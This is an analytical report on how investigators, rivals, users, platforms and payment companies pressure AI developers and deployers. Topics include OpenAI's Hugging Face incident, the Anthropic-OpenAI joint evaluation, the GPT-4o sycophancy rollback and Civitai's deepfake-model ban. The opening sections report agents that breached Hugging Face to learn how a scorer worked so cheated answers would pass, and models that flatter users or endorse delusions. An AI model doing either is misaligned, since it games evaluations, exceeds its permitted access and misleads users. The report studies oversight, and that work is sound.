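In its July account, OpenAI described the agents as intent on obtaining solutions to the test. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had already worked out how to generate the answers. The agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. Locking away the answers would not have removed that motive. OpenAI's August account also describes the agents' mistake about the scorer.

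The investigators could say much less about OpenAI's conduct. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to examine only 7 to 13 July. According to the investigators, the official period began on 26 June, but almost every transcript they read dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the agents' behaviour during training in the spring, OpenAI's handling of the incident, and its planned repairs. Their work therefore doesn't establish whether staff were right to leave the test running on 27 June, or whether the repairs work.

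OpenAI could also remove any non-public information apart from the basic terms of the engagement. The investigators' private report quoted more than 100 passages of the models' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the published version. Wijk and colleagues say they marked every redaction that mattered to their conclusions. They stand by those conclusions, but admit that the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting investigators influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction.

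On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* accused OpenAI of imposing very restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, and a law to force companies to grant it after serious incidents if they refuse. METR has since called for deeper independent investigations, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would run the models themselves, interview staff, read complete transcripts and search the training data for similar behaviour. Interviews could have addressed the decision of 27 June, and a search of the training data could show how long the problem had been developing.

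The advantage of a voluntary, limited investigation is that it can begin while the company is still working out what happened. Wijk and colleagues thought early access was very valuable and considered OpenAI forthcoming. A legal right of access would probably produce a more complete account, but a company that expects to be inspected may also keep fewer written records.

### The training pause and the new rules

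By 26 August OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and it had moved staff to security and safety work. OpenAI said these measures came at significant cost and delayed its research. A costly measure is better evidence of changed conduct than a new policy document, although outsiders could not check the cost.

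OpenAI announced the pause before the investigators published their report, so the published report cannot have caused it. Their private reports might have contributed, since they had given OpenAI two by mid-August. OpenAI says it was strengthening its safeguards partly because of the incident and, "separately", because of the capabilities of its forthcoming Astra model, which is a reason unrelated to monitoring. It might have slowed down for Astra even without the incident.

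The new rules address the failures of May and June more directly. OpenAI already used automated monitors to read the reasoning of many of its models, but not in the tests that led to the breach. It now requires them in all reinforcement learning and all evaluations where a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol can use tools. The most serious alerts go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. On 27 June, staff confirmed that the suspicious activity was real and still let the test run. Under the new rule, a comparable alert should lead to a pause if it is rated at the top level of severity.

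OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is a generous test, because the company improved its monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour after studying the incident. A better measure would be how often future alerts lead to a pause, and how quickly. To measure this, an outside assessor would need OpenAI's records of both the alerts and the decisions. Counting pauses alone would not work, since fewer pauses could mean better-behaved models or less cautious staff.

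California's lawsuit came in November, after OpenAI had made the July and August changes, so officials may have influenced those changes only through what OpenAI expected them to do. The agreements with embedded evaluators also came in November, and by then months of criticism, the lawsuit and rival companies' pledges were all possible reasons for them.

Internal discovery therefore best explains the first halt to the tests, and information from Hugging Face best explains how OpenAI realised that it was responsible. The public admission, the pause and the new rules all came after outsiders knew about the breach, but the severity of the incident and the arrival of Astra explain much of what OpenAI did equally well. The clearest effect of publicity was a detailed public record of the earlier warnings, which OpenAI had not mentioned in public until an outsider was hurt.

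### Do audits improve only what they measure?

Critics of published audits object that a company will fix the publicized fault and leave similar ones alone. Face analysis offers some support for this. In 2019 the US standards agency NIST tested how well 189 face-recognition algorithms could decide whether two photographs show the same person, a different task from the one audited in Gender Shades. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for African-American and Asian faces than for white ones. The wider problem had therefore persisted in the industry after Gender Shades. But NIST's sample covered most of the industry, including many companies that Gender Shades never named, so its results don't show that the three named companies neglected everything else.

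Companies can also choose a flattering version of the audited measure. IBM reported a 3.46% error rate for its new service on darker-skinned women, but the follow-up audit found 16.97%. IBM had counted only the guesses in which its system was at least 99% confident, while the auditors counted every guess, as a customer relying on the service would have to. Fixing a problem found by an audit can also cause other harm. To make its systems more accurate for a wider range of people, IBM built a new collection of faces from Flickr photographs without the subjects' consent.

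The named companies' overall error rates fell along with the gaps between groups, so better results for darker-skinned women did not come from worse results for everyone else. The companies probably didn't train on the test, because the researchers had not shared the photographs with any company, though the published paper contained enough information to rebuild the collection. Microsoft set up an internal committee on AI ethics in March 2018, and IBM published principles on trust and transparency in May. In June 2020 IBM left the face-recognition market, Amazon paused police use of its service for at least a year, and Microsoft refused to sell to the police until Congress regulated the technology. The 2020 decisions went far beyond improving accuracy, but they followed mass protests over racial equality, which are a more likely immediate cause than an audit from two years earlier.

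OpenAI's conduct provides evidence for both sides. After the server incident of 5 July, it made a narrow repair without publicity, closing the routes the agents had used, but by 8 July agents had reached the internet by another. The August rules are much broader. They cover training as well as evaluations, and OpenAI says it is also teaching models to stop or ask for help when a task is impossible. Publicity could explain the change, since a company that has to explain itself in public may find it harder to present a single patch as the answer. Equally, a more serious incident could have called for a broader repair.

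An auditor can test the objection by measuring something related that it hasn't announced. For example, one who publishes a company's error rate at guessing sex from a photograph could also record, without publishing, its error rate at matching two photographs of the same person. If only the published figure improves, the company is working to the test. Similarly, if an AI developer promises to watch its hacking tests more closely, an assessor could check how it handles alerts from ordinary coding work.

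## Pressure from rival developers and downstream users

Rivals and customers can also press a developer to change, even without legal powers of their own. A rival can test the developer's public models, or adopt a stricter rule and leave the developer to explain why it hasn't. A customer can complain or take its business elsewhere. Both can also push a developer towards less caution, so an evaluator can't assume that more pressure means better conduct.

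### What rivals know and what they stand to gain

Staff at a rival developer train similar models, so they know from experience how these systems fail and how a test can mislead. They also have private tests and can run them on their own models for comparison.

A rival also gains when a competitor looks bad, so it has reason both to search hard for faults and to choose tests on which its own models do well. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, reports that OpenAI changed several benchmark results for GPT-6 Astra after announcing the model on 3 September 2026. In some cases Astra's figures improved and those for Anthropic's models got worse. The changes may have been honest corrections, but readers had to rely on one competitor for both sets of numbers.

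The tested company has its own commercial worries, because a rival that studies its model closely could use what it learns to build a better one. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using its Claude models to improve competing products. In 2025 it accused an OpenAI team of breaking this rule and cut off the team's access, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI co-founder calls for AI labs to safety-test rival models*. Shortly before that, another group at OpenAI had tested Claude for safety with Anthropic's agreement. OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba said the cutoff was unrelated to the safety testing.

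### The joint evaluation of 2025

That safety testing was part of an exchange in which each company ran its internal tests for misbehaviour on the other's public models in June and early July 2025. Both published their results on 27 August. Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, and OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each also tested its own models for comparison. They used each other's paid developer APIs, and each relaxed some external filters so that the other could examine the model itself.

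*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the exercise. Most of its evidence came from an automated auditor, a version of Claude that invented unusual situations and held long conversations with the model under test. Another Claude model then scored the conversations, with no indication of which model was under test unless that model identified itself. OpenAI (2025) mostly used its existing sets of attacks and difficult questions.

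| Tester | Behaviour | Main result | Complication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Helping with harmful requests | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often cooperated, usually after a simple request; o3 was far more cautious | In a second, open-ended test, o3 did no better than Claude |
| Anthropic | Flattering users or endorsing their delusions | Every model except o3 struggled to some degree; Claude Opus 4 and GPT-4.1 endorsed delusions most often | The scores depend heavily on which situations the auditor tried |
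| OpenAI | Obeying the operator's instructions over the user's | Claude matched or beat o3 | OpenAI's testers had found the attacks by probing OpenAI's own models |
| OpenAI | Resisting jailbreaks | Claude did worse than o3 and o4-mini | Grading errors exaggerated the gap |
| OpenAI | Inventing facts | Claude refused up to 70% of questions; o3 and o4-mini answered more and invented more | The models could not look anything up |
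| OpenAI | Scheming | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 had the lowest rates | Claude Opus 4 did worse with its reasoning switched on |

The distortions sometimes favoured the tester and sometimes its rival. Anthropic used a text-only set-up that it had built for Claude, and GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with tools in about 6% of conversations. But OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions favoured Claude, since attacks designed for OpenAI's models may miss weaknesses in a rival's. On one jailbreak test, OpenAI's automatic grader scored Claude slightly below o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI's researchers then read many of the failures and concluded that most of the gap came from the grader, which tended to mark tactful refusals as compliance. This check suggests that OpenAI was not only trying to embarrass its rival.

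Both companies may also have had reason to be gentle, because each knew the other was about to publish. They exchanged results beforehand to avoid misunderstandings, which helps catch mistakes but also lets each side ask for softer wording.

### Did the exercise change either company?

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in early August, after the tests but before the reports, and said that it was much better at avoiding flattery, invented facts and misuse. Anthropic had found problems with flattery and misuse in OpenAI's models, but those results came only a few weeks before the launch and are unlikely to have shaped GPT-5. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's findings "generally align with our own active research priorities", and it attributed some of the progress on misuse to a new training method. It also had a more obvious reason to work on flattery, since it had withdrawn an update to GPT-4o in April because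 of it.

Anthropic tested its next model, Claude Opus 4.1, after the exercise and found significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on flattery. Its own tests had found both faults in Opus 4, so it did not need OpenAI to discover them. OpenAI's distinctive findings were about other problems, such as Claude being willing to answer some harmful questions if the user put them in the past tense. Bowman and colleagues say they learned about Claude's limitations from OpenAI's results, but do not link any particular change to those findings.

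An effect is more likely to show up in the companies' tests. Anthropic says the exercise showed it many ways to improve its evaluations, and OpenAI re-examined some of its own. Both are examples of learning, which can happen without pressure. To look for an effect on the models, each company could have repeated its tests on the other's next release. If faults that only the rival had found shrank as quickly as those the developer already knew about, the rival would deserve some credit.

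Anthropic expects such joint exercises to remain a small part of its safety testing because they take a lot of organising and require expertise in unfamiliar models. It considers publishing its test materials more scalable, since other developers and outside evaluators can then use them without a joint project.

### Matching a rival's pledge

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised outside evaluators desks, badges, laptops and "permissions mostly comparable to what internal risk assessment teams have", according to IBTimes Australia's *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. The same day, Sam Altman called the commitment "a great idea" and wrote that "we will do the same", in a post quoted in Reece's *Pacing the frontier* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs xAI, replied only that "Dario is right".

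Altman's reply is strong evidence that Anthropic influenced the content and timing of OpenAI's promise, but weaker evidence that OpenAI would otherwise have promised nothing. Altman said OpenAI had been discussing the pace of development for weeks, and the company was still facing criticism over the Hugging Face breach.

The companies then kept their promises to different degrees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that the company had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk teams, except to customer data and the models' architecture, and that Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. OpenAI's November agreements gave narrower access. thezvi points out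 that OpenAI presented them as fulfilling the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement in which companies promised to work with outside auditors, and did not mention Altman's pledge.

Rivalry may not explain Anthropic's better terms either, because the press and the evaluator were applying pressure at the same time as the rival. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both companies were seeking significant control over what reviewers could publish. The day before the announcement, METR publicly proposed private staff interviews, timely publication and openness about limits on access. One person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had recently become more open in negotiations.

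Comparisons between companies also understate a pledge's effect when rivals match it. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic's pledge raises its score for outside access from 20 to 60 out of 100, and that OpenAI's score rises from 20 to 45 in response. An evaluator who uses OpenAI as the comparison group will subtract its 25-point gain from Anthropic's 40 and credit the pledge with 15 points, although it produced 65 points of improvement across the two companies.

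### Weakening a pledge because of rivals

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, Semafor reported that month in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. So the policy requires less of Anthropic as its rivals get closer. DeepSeek's relative release levels have a similar weakness.

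The argument for such a condition is that a company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. Amodei made a related point in his September essay, warning that not building the technology could place it "in the hands of authoritarian powers". But every company near the front can reason this way, and then none will pause. Outsiders will also find the condition hard to check, because they cannot see how good the rivals' unreleased models are.

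Developers don't always publicly match a rival's burdensome safety measures. When OpenAI paused some of its training in August 2026, Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require such a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Yet on 31 August Anthropic disclosed, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused some higher-risk training for several weeks. Anyone who scored Anthropic on its reply to OpenAI's pause would have misjudged its conduct.

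An explicit agreement between rival developers could remove their fear of falling behind, but competition law limits what they can agree on. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei wants the US government to grant an antitrust waiver. Shared rules could also protect the companies that propose them from competition. *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (Axios, 2026) notes criticism that the regulation OpenAI and Anthropic support could make it harder for smaller competitors to keep up.

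### What downstream users can do

A dissatisfied user can complain to the developer, publish evidence of the fault or switch to another supplier. A business can also write conditions into its contract, such as a right to see test results or to get advance notice of model changes. The developer loses money when a customer switches, but it may not learn why the customer left, and some leave over price, as Revolut did.

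A large bank may have the bargaining power to negotiate contract terms, but a start-up probably has to accept the standard ones. Publishing evidence requires neither money nor a lawyer, and it contributed to one of the fastest corrections any AI company has described.

### The withdrawal of the flattering GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon reported that it flattered them excessively, praised almost any idea and even supported delusions and destructive plans, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). Simon Willison mentions in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* that several journalists contacted him because they wanted to write about the problem.

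OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that by Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced the company that something was wrong. That night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The full withdrawal came about four days after the full release.

Before launching the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's behaviour, and the results generally looked good. The small group of users who tried the update also seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not identify flattery as the problem. OpenAI's launch process had no test for flattery, although its researchers were already studying related problems. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' unease and went ahead with the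 launch.

User feedback had also helped cause the fault. The update added a training reward based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. People often like agreeable answers when they read them, so a developer that trains on their approval can produce a model that they complain about a few days later. Users may also complain when a model refuses a dangerous request, and a developer that gives in to these complaints will make its model less safe.

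Outsiders deserve more credit for the withdrawal of OpenAI's GPT‑4o update than they do in the case of the face-analysis audits. Routine improvement can't explain withdrawing an update three days after its release. OpenAI already knew about its testers' doubts at launch, so the new evidence came from people using the model. It is still unclear how much the public complaints added to what OpenAI could see in its own usage data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* thanks "everyone who's spoken up", but that doesn't show the company would have kept the update without their complaints.

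OpenAI promised several changes to its process:

- It would treat problems of behaviour, including personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch, even when the numbers looked good.
- It would add tests for flattery to its launch process.
- It would sometimes let volunteers try a model first, and would give more weight to hands-on testing.
- It would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

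OpenAI published its first evaluations of flattery with GPT-5 in August 2025, so it kept at least part of its promise. A better measure would be whether it ever blocked a launch because of a tester's doubts, but only its internal records could show that.

In Anthropic's tests, GPT-4o was still somewhat prone to flattery in the summer. Anthropic tested the version OpenAI offers to software developers, without ChatGPT's additional instructions and filters, so the result doesn't show that the withdrawal failed.

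Users could correct this fault quickly because it was visible in ordinary conversation. They would be much less likely to notice a model that occasionally deceives its operator, and someone who gets help with a crime has no reason to complain.

### The right to complain under the EU AI Act

Article 89(2) of the EU's AI Act lets a company that builds an AI system on someone else's general-purpose model complain formally to the European Commission if it believes that the model's provider has broken Articles 53 to 55 (European Commission, *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026). These articles cover technical documentation, information for downstream companies, copyright and a public summary of the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also evaluate and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect their models from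 attack.

The complaint has to identify the company making it, explain why that company qualifies, give reasons and include enough information for the Commission to assess the allegation. The Commission promises confidentiality, but *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*, an article in the marketing trade publication PPC Land, reports that the accused provider can see the file when it defends itself. A small firm therefore has to put its own name to an accusation against a supplier it depends on. PPC Land expects this to affect how often companies use the channel. A low number of complaints could mean that providers are obeying the rules or that their customers are afraid to accuse them.

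Someone who only uses ChatGPT has no such right. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* accepts complaints from individuals about certain AI systems but excludes breaches of Articles 53 to 55. People who work with a provider professionally can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool. So a software company could in principle complain that its supplier had not documented a model properly, but a person whose delusions the model had encouraged could not use the same channel.

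### When users run their own copy

If GPT-4o had been an open-weight model, OpenAI could not have restored the old version for everyone, let alone in about 24 hours. Roetzer, a commentator quoted by the Marketing AI Institute, called this a problem at the time. However, people with their own copies could have kept the old version by not installing the update.

| Route | Hosted model | Downloaded model |
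|---|---|---|
| Complaint | The developer can correct the fault for every user | The developer can publish a better version, but users have to install it |
| Switching supplier | The developer loses revenue | The developer loses little, apart from some reputation |
| Contract terms | Can bind the developer | Usually bind only a cloud company or contractor, if the user pays one |
| Publishing evidence | The model may change before anyone can repeat the test | Anyone can repeat the test on the same file |
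| EU complaint | Open to companies that build on the model | Also open, but fewer duties apply to some open models |

With a downloaded model, publishing evidence works best, because the developer can't dispute the result by pointing to a later version. A downstream company can also complain under the EU AI Act if the provider has placed the model on the EU market. But the Act exempts models under free and open-source licences from the duties on documentation and information for downstream companies, unless the models pose systemic risks. Those are the duties a downstream company is best placed to check.

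Users can also repair the model themselves or ask a hosting platform to remove it, but neither gives the developer much reason to behave differently next time. A developer such as DeepSeek, which also sells access to its models, has customers to lose, and their complaints may improve the next version it publishes for download. A developer that sells nothing risks only its reputation, and someone who posts a model under a pseudonym may have no reputation to lose.

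## Enforcement against deployers once the weights are public

After a deployer has a copy of a model, the licensor can still sue over broken terms, and the hosting platform can delete files and close accounts. A payment company can stop handling the deployer's money, and a court or regulator can order damages, fines or removal. They can act only on what they notice, and they can see almost nothing of a model that someone runs privately. Deployers who publish an adapted model or an application are easier to check, because anyone can inspect the files.

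### Notices that hardly anyone checks

Even permissive licences such as MIT and Apache 2.0 require anyone who redistributes the work to include the licence text and keep the copyright notice, but hardly anyone checks whether they do. In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) looked for both items in thousands of models and datasets on Hugging Face, and in applications on GitHub. Their software compared the files with more than 32,000 licence texts.

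| Permissively labelled items | Number | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets on Hugging Face | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Large organisations did no better than hobbyists. Of 462 models and datasets from the 15 most-followed verified organisations in the sample, only seven met both requirements, and 12 of the 15 had not included a full licence text with any of theirs.

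That doesn't amount to 455 breaches, because a developer can't break its own licence by leaving the text out of its own model. The omission does, however, leave anyone who reuses the model with no notice to keep. Applications that use a fully documented model are better evidence of deployers' conduct. Jewitt and colleagues found 2,104 links between such a model and an application, and the application had kept the model's notice in 121 of them (5.8%). Some of the missing notices may still be lawful, because an application that only downloads the model from Hugging Face when it runs arguably never distributes it.

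Jewitt and colleagues think the gap between the two sites arises because their design shapes people's habits. GitHub users expect to see a licence file, while Hugging Face asks uploaders to choose a licence label. Hugging Face's documentation also requires the file, but the platform doesn't enforce this. Penalties probably have little to do with the gap. Applications and models have different authors, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of design. Hugging Face could easily test that effect by adding the file automatically whenever an uploader picks a label.

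The audit measures attribution, so its results fairly show how people treat a minor duty when nobody enforces it. They don't show how many would obey a ban on harassment or malware, because a charity might drop the notice from a harmless translation tool while someone who uses a model to harass people might keep it.

### What each enforcer can do

| Who acts | How they learn of a breach | Penalty | Cost of applying it |
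|---|---|---|---|
| Licence holder | By searching public models and applications, or from a tip | A claim for damages or an order to stop | Lawyers, and the work of finding the person behind an account |
| Hosting platform | From users' reports, journalists or scans of uploads | Deleting the file or closing the account | Small for one file, large for a whole site; some wrong removals |
| Payment company | From press coverage or checks on its business customers | Ending card payments | The fees from one customer |
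| Court or regulator | From victims, police or the press | Damages, fines or criminal penalties, where a law applies | A long investigation, often involving other countries |

Developers who release models under open licences have some legal precedent for enforcing them. Jewitt and colleagues cite *Jacobsen v. Katzer*, in which an American court treated the conditions of an open-source licence as enforceable under copyright law, and a French appeal court's 2024 award of substantial damages against the telecoms company Orange. Both cases were about ordinary software, however, and copyright may not protect a model's weights at all. Developers also have little reason to sue, because someone who gives a model away loses almost nothing when a stranger drops the licence notice, and a lawsuit would cost far more than it could recover.

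Courts and regulators can impose the heaviest penalties, but only for conduct that a law covers. In July 2025 it was illegal in both the United States and Britain to share sexual images of people without their consent, but neither country had explicitly banned distributing the tools that make them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*. A victim could go to the police about an image but had no clear legal complaint about the model that produced it. Platforms and payment companies have done most of the enforcement against these models.

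### Civitai before the ban

Civitai hosts add-ons that adapt an image generator to a particular style, character or person. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models tagged "Celebrity" on the site at the end of 2024, which users had downloaded almost 15 million times since it opened in November 2022. Among about 2,000 hand-labelled models of real people on Civitai and Hugging Face, the paper found that some 96% imitated women, and it found no sign that any of the people had consented.

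Civitai banned sexual images of real people but allowed models that could produce them, as long as the sample images weren't sexual. Hugging Face's written policy was stricter. It banned content published without the consent of the people it represents, and Hawkins and colleagues conclude that all the models of real people they found there probably broke this rule. Across the two families of image generator they examined on both sites, they counted 197 such models on Hugging Face and 1,884 on Civitai. They can't say whether the stricter rule kept Hugging Face's number low or whether uploaders preferred Civitai, which made such models easy to tag and find.

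The uploaders had little money at stake. Celebrity models had earned about $1,500 in tips altogether, or roughly four cents per model. Half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one model, while one had posted 975.

### Payment companies and the ban of May 2025

Civitai, by contrast, depended on card payments for memberships and an on-site currency that users spent on generating images. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of sexual content under pressure from payment processors, as 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* reports. It also stopped uploaders from earning money on content featuring real people and made that content harder to find.

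404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reports that Civitai lost its card processor despite these steps and would stop taking card payments on 23 May. The same month, Civitai announced a ban on all models designed to imitate real people, citing new AI rules in the United States and Europe as part of the reason, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. 404 Media had been reporting on abuse of Civitai's models for some time.

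Three kinds of outside pressure therefore coincided. Pressure from payment companies seems to have been the strongest, because they had already obtained a policy change in April and could cut off much of Civitai's income within days. But the threat of new laws may have made the payment companies nervous, in which case lawmakers deserve some of the credit.

Payment companies are also blunt enforcers. They act to limit their own legal and commercial risk, not to protect the people in the images or the uploaders, and nobody can appeal to them on the merits of a particular model. The ban covered models of politicians that someone might want for satire, as well as models made for abuse. Its supporters can reply that the great majority of the models depicted female celebrities, and that no platform could have found tens of thousands of people and asked for their consent.

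### What Civitai deleted and what moved

Researchers at the University of Zurich found that Civitai deleted at least 50,000 models of real people after the change, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. This fits the earlier count, which would have grown to about 46,000 after five more months at the December 2024 rate of almost 2,400 new celebrity models a month.

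Civitai gave uploaders a short period of notice, which was fairer to them but also gave other users time to make copies. A group had begun organising an archive earlier in May, when the site first signalled that its rules would change. In July 404 Media compared the archive with the Zurich researchers' list of deleted models and found more than 5,000 of the deleted models on Hugging Face, many under names that did not indicate their purpose.

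Hugging Face did not answer the outlet's questions. 404 Media found no explicit ban on models of real people in the company's content policy, although Hawkins and colleagues had read the policy as forbidding them. Hugging Face had previously enforced something close to such a ban when it took down several models that imitated the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, singing. One of its co-founders said that impersonation without consent broke the site's terms. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* reports that similar models of Joe Biden stayed up.

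More than a week after the July report, the re-uploaded models were still available. Transformer then sent Hugging Face links to the models it had reviewed. By 24 July, Hugging Face had removed only some of them and had not closed the accounts of the most prolific uploaders. A spokesperson said that staff were always working to identify content that broke the guidelines, and invited people to report it.

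Hugging Face's response therefore depended on outsiders finding each file, which is slow and leaves the uploader free to post another. Closing accounts would probably achieve more for the same effort, since a few users appeared to have uploaded much of the material.

### Tools that run on the platform

Hugging Face came under pressure again in July 2026, this time over tools that run on its website instead of models that people download. AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) examined image-editing tools that third parties built and Hugging Face hosted. The watchdog found evidence that only 3% of nearly 500 tools checked their output, and none screened requests.

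AI Forensics also set up its own tools, without advertising them for sexual use, and recorded what visitors asked for. Sexual requests made up 73% of the total. Of these, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise a person, and 6.7% targeted a minor. The visitors had no reason to think anyone was studying them, so the results are closer to baseline conduct than almost any other evidence on deployers and users. But the sample includes only people who went looking for a free image editor on one website, so the results may not apply to people who run a downloaded model at home.

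Two days later Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face on behalf of her side of Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026), asking it to explain by 20 August how many such tools it had removed and how a victim could report one. She noted that Hugging Face had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in developers' safeguards but considered it technically impossible to filter requests or scan images across the whole site.

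Filters exist for individual models. In *Monet*, a study of image models across several platforms, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) tested five safety mechanisms on six models that people had adapted for prohibited uses. The best one reacted to 96% of harmful requests, while the filter most widely available to developers reacted to only 17%. They tested only harmful requests, so the results don't show how often the filters would block innocent ones. A site with thousands of differently built tools would also have to make a filter work with each. Hugging Face's objection may be reasonable for the whole site, but it is weaker for the few most popular image editors.

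### What remained available in 2026

Wang, Xu and Lin (September 2026) collected image models from eight platforms, up to the end of May, and found 23,947 whose descriptions openly advertised a use that at least one major platform bans or restricts. This definition is broad. About three quarters of the models were for sexual or nude images, which may be legal, and more than a third were for copying protected characters. Only 935 imitated real people.

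The 935 and the 34,439 celebrity models of 2024 were counted differently, so the gap between them doesn't show that 97% had gone. Hawkins and colleagues counted everything with a particular tag on Civitai. Wang, Xu and Lin searched for keywords and then judged each model by its description, so they would have missed most copies with uninformative names, and many of the models re-uploaded to Hugging Face had such names. Wang, Xu and Lin call their totals a lower bound.

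They also found that 8,318 of the 23,947 models were listed on an archive site that publishes no content policy. Of these, 997 were still publicly available although Civitai had removed the originals. That is 11.99% of the archived models and about 4% of the full collection, though the study's abstract gives the first figure as a share of the models without specifying the archived ones. Neither percentage is a displacement rate, which would be the number of copies still available divided by the number of all models that Civitai had removed, including those that nobody archived.

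Civitai's April 2025 rules seem to have increased archiving immediately. The archive site recorded a very large number of models arriving from Civitai on 24 April, the day after the announcement and a month before the ban on real people. Uploads to Civitai barely changed. The study counts 451 new models there in April and 446 in May.

That comparison is less informative than it seems. It covers every kind of advertised misuse, while the ban on models of real people took effect only in late May. The data also include only models still online in 2026, so any that Civitai had deleted by then are missing from both months. If uploaders had posted far more forbidden models in April than in May and Civitai had deleted them all, the two totals could still look the same.

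### How much did the ban achieve?

From Civitai's own records, the ban looks like a complete success for the 50,000 models it deleted. The fall across all platforms is smaller, because some of the models reappeared elsewhere. If R is the number deleted and d is the share that reappears, then

overall fall = R × (1 − d)

and d can be anything from 0 to 1.

| How many deleted models reappear | Still available elsewhere | Fall on Civitai | Overall fall |
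|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 (100%) |
| Only the 5,000 that 404 Media found | 5,000 | 50,000 | 45,000 (90%) |
| Half | 25,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 (50%) |
| All | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 |

The 5,000 copies on Hugging Face rule out the first row for July 2025, so the overall fall was between zero and 45,000. The range is wide because nobody knows how many copies went to other sites or private drives. Finding more copies can only lower the upper limit. To raise the lower limit, someone would have to take a random sample of the deleted models and search thoroughly for copies of each. If they found copies of 30 out of 100, for example, the best estimate of the fall would be at most 70%, since they might have missed some.

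Deleted models can also reappear but be used less, because a copy with a meaningless name on another site is harder to find and many people won't bother looking. If every deleted model reappears but each gets only a fifth of its former downloads, downloads fall by 80%. If only a tenth reappear but those keep all their users, downloads fall by 90%, assuming the models were equally popular. The two outcomes are similar for the people depicted, even though the number of available models doesn't fall in the first case and falls by 90% in the second.

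These bounds leave out other effects. The ban couldn't remove copies that people had already downloaded, but it closed the most convenient place to publish new models of real people, where almost 2,400 had been appearing each month. If most of those uploaders gave up, this may have been the ban's largest benefit. Half of them had posted only one model, which suggests that many were not committed enough to look for another site, but no one has measured how many uploaders did.

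No one knows whether people made fewer abusive images, either. Hawkins and colleagues note that the platforms cannot supply figures on this, because people generate the images on their own machines.

### Tracing copies and derived models

404 Media could match models across two sites because the Zurich researchers had recorded each one's hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file. Identical files have the same hash, and different files practically never share one by accident. Wang, Xu and Lin propose that platforms share the hashes of models they have removed, so that others can recognise exact copies. This would take few resources and produce almost no false alarms. It would have let Hugging Face find many of the re-uploaded models without relying on a journalist to identify them.

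A hash stops identifying a model file once anyone changes the file, even slightly. Further training, merging two models or saving the file in another format all produce a new hash. Hashes therefore identify models much more reliably when archivists preserve them unchanged than when deployers adapt them or want to hide where they came from.

Provenance records can cover adapted models. Hugging Face lets uploaders declare their base model, and Jewitt and colleagues found that uploaders had done so for 29.6% of its models in August 2025. Only 7.1% of models had declared training data. Among the image models in *Monet*, 92% had a declared base model, even though their creators openly advertised forbidden uses. Add-on creators have a practical reason to name the base model, because users need to know which generator an add-on works with.

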